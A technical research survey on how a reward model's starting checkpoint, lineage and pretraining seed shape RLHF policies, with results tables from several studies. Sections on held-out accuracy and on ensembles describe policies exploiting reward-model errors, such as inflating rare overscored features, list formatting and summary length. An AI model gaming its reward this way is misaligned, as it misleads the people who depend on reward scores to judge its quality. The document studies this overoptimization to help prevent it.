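Among stylistic preferences, length provides the best case for starting from a vote-trained checkpoint. Wang and colleagues tracked how their WorldPM models used length and formatting during training on forum votes. Forum users tend to vote for longer answers, but early in training the models' choices depended on length even more than the votes did.

Very early in training, a model chose correctly in 82% of held-out pairs where the longer answer had won the vote, but in only 57% where the shorter one had. As training went on, accuracy stayed about the same on pairs where the longer answer had won and kept rising on the others. The model had quickly learned that longer answers usually win, then gradually learned to recognize the exceptions. Larger models also relied less on length and formatting.

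A short run on human comparisons might never get past the first stage, so a vote-trained start would help if what it had learned carried over. Wang and colleagues tracked the correlation between their models' choices and length during vote training, but they don't report it after further training on human comparisons. Their benchmark results give indirect evidence of whether this happens, because their correction for length and formatting should help most when a reward model relies too much on style. The table shows how many points the correction added, first for the ordinary start and then for the vote-trained one, on three tests with responses that look better than they are.

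| Model and test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, OffsetBias | 15.1 → 4.2 | 8.7 → 4.8 | 9.9 → 5.2 |
| 7 billion, RM-Bench chat | 26.4 → 17.1 | 22.9 → 14.3 | 25.2 → 15.9 |
| 7 billion, RewardBench Chat Hard | 18.8 → 9.1 | 16.0 → 12.5 | 15.5 → 12.6 |
| 72 billion, OffsetBias | 6.9 → 4.0 | 2.8 → 2.2 | 4.7 → 5.6 |
| 72 billion, RM-Bench chat | 3.5 → 6.2 | 9.3 → 8.9 | 8.5 → 8.9 |
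| 72 billion, RewardBench Chat Hard | 15.5 → 7.0 | 8.9 → 5.4 | 10.1 → 9.2 |

For the smaller model, the correction added less after vote training in all nine cases, even with 800,000 human comparisons. This suggests that the vote-trained start kept at least part of its advantage. For the larger model, the correction added less in six of the nine cases, and the differences were clearest with the smallest dataset. With 800,000 comparisons, the two starts were within about a point of each other on all three tests. The larger model usually needed less correction even without vote training, so vote training had less to improve. Training on 800,000 comparisons may also determine how much the model relies on style, regardless of its starting checkpoint.

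## Whether the starting checkpoint matters once a policy is trained against the reward model

The preferences a reward model inherits from its starting checkpoint matter in practice only if they change the policy trained against it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to whether they do, because reinforcement learning steers the policy towards responses the reward model scores too highly, even if such responses were very rare in the comparisons. The few experiments that train a policy sometimes find large differences between reward models that looked equally good beforehand.

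### Why held-out accuracy can miss the effect

Suppose one response in 10,000 has an odd feature. The reward model scores that response 0.5 too high because of something it inherited from its starting checkpoint. A test set of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 responses, so about one of them has the feature. If the reward model gets that response's comparison wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points.

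Suppose we now train a policy against this reward model with a penalty of β = 0.05. The best policy reweights responses by exp(r/β), so an extra 0.5 in the score multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share of responses with the feature rises from 0.01% to 69%. Real training usually stops before this optimum, but it moves the share in the same direction. The comparisons used to train the reward model also contain few responses with the feature, so they do little to correct the score.

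Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of an apparent improvement depends on the particular reward model. They had 3-billion-parameter reward models with nearly equal accuracy each pick the best of 64 summaries. On average, each model scored its own pick 2.88 and a random summary 0.67. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with a different seed scored the same picks 2.63, and those with a different pretraining seed scored them 2.35. About 11% of the improvement therefore disappeared with a new fine-tuning seed, and 24% with a new pretraining seed.

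Reinforcement learning made the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses differ more, especially when the penalty was weak. The rankings differed most between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

### POLAR's extra stage helps the policy more than the accuracy

POLAR's policy-discrimination stage added almost nothing to preference accuracy, but *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* also reports results from training a policy against each kind of reward model. The policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, was trained with PPO on prompts from a set of 1.25 million. Each prompt came with a reference written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or one of two DeepSeek models. The table gives the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks for each reward model size.

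| Training of the reward model | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (initial policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Rankings without references | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Rankings with references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Policy discrimination, then rankings with references | 62.60 | 63.18 |

References improved the policy by 1.85 points with the smaller reward model and 1.03 with the larger. The extra stage added another 3.15 and 2.42 points. But references improved the reward models' accuracy far more than the extra stage did. The two 7-billion-parameter reward models that used references were almost equally accurate, yet the one with the extra stage produced a clearly better policy.

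One plausible reason is that the extra stage trains the model on text from 184 policies, including text with signs of repetitive loops. When a policy drifts during reinforcement learning, its responses may then be closer to text the reward model was trained on.

With the larger reward model, the extra stage added 6.2 points on general tasks and 5.0 on instruction following, but at most 1.4 on coding, reasoning, mathematics or knowledge. The general tasks include benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, where a language model grades open-ended answers. That grader might score responses higher simply because they resemble GPT-4o's, and POLAR's extra stage trains a reward model to detect resemblance. But when the researchers fine-tuned the policy directly on the references, its average stayed at 56.44 and its score on general tasks rose by only 1.2 points. So imitating the references doesn't by itself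 explain the gain.

The ablation does not show why the extra stage helped. The reward model without that stage got no other training in its place, and ordinary text prediction on the same data might have helped too.

The policy was also unusually similar to those in POLAR's pool of 184, which included 78 checkpoints of InternLM3-8B-base. Judging by its name, that is the pretrained model behind the policy. POLAR also outperformed other reward models when used to train a Llama and two Qwen assistants, but all three were in the pool too. It might help less with a policy from outside the pool.

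### A reward model from another branch of post-training

Malik and colleagues tested more directly whether a reward model should start from a checkpoint related to the policy. They used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy's average was 54.1. They used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so all 17 descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Some started from Tulu checkpoints and others from Meta's Instruct model. These two groups share a pretrained model and differ only in post-training, though Malik and colleagues describe this as a difference in lineage.

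The table shows the runs that used the same learning rate and one epoch of reward-model training. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their values are comparable only within a column.

| Starting checkpoint | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
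| Llama Instruct, second run | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT, second run | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Trained on the same comparisons, the reward models started from Llama Instruct did better on the benchmark and at choosing among 16 responses, but the policies trained against them scored 3.1 to 5.9 points worse. One of these policies barely improved on the initial policy. Another scored 56.4, no better than a policy trained against a Tulu-based reward model whose labels the team had deliberately flipped.

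Within the Tulu branch, the stage made little difference. Two reward models that started from Tulu's final checkpoint, taken after reinforcement learning, produced policies that scored 59.8 and 59.9. So the reward model didn't need to start from an exact copy of the policy.

A difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain this result, though the result appears to support the argument in *Llama 2* that a reward model should know what the policy knows. Tulu and Llama Instruct got nearly all their knowledge from the same pretraining. If the Llama-based reward models had lacked important facts, they should also have done worse at picking the best of 16 Tulu responses, but they did better.

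Another possibility is that PPO reaches responses that best-of-N sampling doesn't. Eisenstein and colleagues give log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper limit on the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original policy. That limit is about 1.8 for 16 responses, and reinforcement learning went much further in their experiments. The Llama-based reward models could be reliable near the original policy and unreliable farther away.

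Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. But a lower β lets the policy move farther, so if the problem is that the policy had already moved too far, testing a higher β would be more informative.

PPO's value function could also be responsible. If it starts from the reward model's weights, as in the OpenAI-style pipelines, a Llama-based value function might be worse at predicting the final score from an unfinished Tulu response. Best-of-N sampling has no value function, so this explanation would fit both results.

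The comparisons used to train the reward model also affect the policy. Training the Tulu-based reward model only on Skywork's data, instead of on both Skywork's and Tulu's, made the resulting policy 1.9 points worse. Tulu's data includes responses from the policy itself.

### Reward models from other families

The POLAR experiments incidentally test whether it helps to start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is also one of the four policies. The table shows how many points each policy gained on the 20 benchmarks when trained against each of four existing reward models.

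| Reward model and its starting family | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B (InternLM2) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (Llama 3.1) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B (Gemma 2) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM 72B (Qwen) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The Llama-based reward model was no more useful to the Llama policy than to the Qwen ones. Skywork trained its Gemma-based model on the same comparisons, and that model did slightly better with all four policies, though it is more than three times as large. Its lead was smallest with the Llama policy, at 0.2 points compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. That difference could be a small benefit of matching the reward model to the policy, or chance. There is a stronger hint of such a benefit in the results for the InternLM2 reward model, which helped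 the InternLM3 policy most and the larger Qwen policy not at all.

These results don't suggest that a reward model from another family usually ruins training. But the policies had already been through full post-training, so they had less to gain than Tulu's SFT model. A mismatch may do more harm when the policy still has a lot to learn from its rewards.

### Two accurate reward models can teach at different speeds

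Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* studies those distances through the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses the policy is likely to write. When the variance is low, the policy's responses all get about the same score.

Take a question with three possible answers and two reward models that score them as follows.

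| Response | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct but confusing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both reward models rank all three pairs correctly, so both are 100% accurate. If a strong policy writes a clear answer half the time and a confusing one otherwise, the variance of its reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.16 under the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01 under the second.

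To see how this affects learning, let p be the probability of the clear answer and θ its log-odds, which training adjusts. The average reward changes with θ at the rate

p(1 − p) × (score of the clear answer − score of the confusing one)

At p = 0.5, that is 0.20 for the first reward model and 0.05 for the second. With small steps and no penalty, the policy takes four times as long to reach any given share of clear answers when trained against the second.

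For a weaker policy that writes a confusing answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, the figures swap, and the policy learns four times as fast from the second reward model. Neither reward model is better for both policies. Multiplying all the second model's scores by four would remove its disadvantage for the strong policy, but it would also widen the gap between confusing and wrong answers to 3.2. Under a fixed penalty, that would let a weaker policy drift much farther.

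The paper proves a general version of this result. If V is the initial policy's average reward variance, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), however accurate the reward model is. The proof that the best reward model depends on the initial policy uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

The experiments used ArmoRM's scores in place of human judgments. The researchers trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own responses. Raising that share from zero to 100% increased the reward model's variance from 0.31 to 0.63. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 66.0% on the policy's own responses but fell from 76.2% to 63.0% on other models' responses.

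They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.11 by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. This model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy on other models' responses had a correlation of −0.51. The artificial reward model contributes to the negative correlation, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

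High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a test of four public reward models on other policies, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but did not raise ArmoRM's scores the most.

This could explain why Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among Tulu's responses but poor at training the policy. They may have ranked the responses correctly while scoring them close together. Malik and colleagues don't report reward variance, so this is a guess. The five Pythia reward models all started from the same SFT checkpoint, so those experiments don't show whether the starting checkpoint affects the variance.

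### Combining reward models with different starts

If each pretrained model passes on its own errors, averaging reward models built on several of them should cancel some of those errors. Two older lines of work tried this. Using reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) compared single models with two kinds of ensemble, each averaging the scores of five models. The five models either shared a pretrained network and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, or each had its own pretraining seed. The table shows the percentage of chosen responses that beat one from the SFT policy, according to a larger reward model.

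| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

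Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better in every row, and their advantage could be much larger under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task and a weak penalty, the judge scored the resulting policies −0.35 for a single reward model, 0.04 for an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 1.22 for an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. Doubling the penalty raised the scores to 1.03, 1.50 and 1.75. The lower scores under the weaker penalty are a sign that all three policies were exploiting errors in the reward, but the score fell least for the policy trained against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

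The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it assessed, so it may have shared some of their errors. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on those comparisons, also preferred the ensembles. Its judgments showed the policy getting worse with further training in more cases than the first judge's did.

Some errors remained even when the ensemble's five reward models started from checkpoints pretrained with different seeds. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparisons used a list format, but about half of the policy's responses did after training against the ensemble. On the summarization task, the policy's summaries doubled in length. Averaging can't remove an error that all five reward models make, and these five shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of comparisons.

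Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, so only one network has to run. On summarization, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automated judge used in place of human raters.

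To vary the starting checkpoint, one version of the method saves several checkpoints during one SFT run, trains a reward model from each, and averages the results. The reward models differ more than they would if they all started from the final checkpoint.

Averaging weights works only if the networks share a pretrained model, however, so their starting checkpoints can't differ much. Two separately pretrained networks might compute the same feature in different units, such as unit 3 of one and unit 7 of the other. Averaging their weights position by position would then mix each feature with an unrelated one. Weight averaging therefore can't use the variation between pretraining seeds, which helped Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles most.

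*UMM-RM* (2025) describes a move towards mixture-of-experts reward models, which contain several specialized sub-networks, or experts, and usually send each input to only some of them. It notes that scoring generally takes more compute with these designs, and proposes merging the experts.

### Start, lineage, size and data

Most of these experiments change something else along with the starting checkpoint.

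| Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|
| POLAR with and without its extra stage | Amount of training, and exposure to text from the policy's relatives |
| Tulu and Llama Instruct starts | Quality of the post-training, as well as its match to the policy |
| Existing reward models from several families | Size, and usually comparisons and training method |
| Different pretraining seeds | Nothing else, but all the starts are of the same kind |

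The Tulu result is the most important one to explain, because the experiment used only one policy. Llama Instruct might be a poor starting point for any policy's reward model, or only for a Tulu policy's. Researchers could find out by training a Llama Instruct policy against both groups of reward models. If the Llama-based reward models then did better, the likely cause would be the match between policy and starting checkpoint, whereas if the Tulu-based ones did better again, the cause would be the checkpoints themselves.

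None of the experiments here trains policies against two reward models that differ only in whether they started from a raw or an assistant checkpoint. This is the choice developers most often face, and adding a reward model started from raw Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same comparisons would test it.
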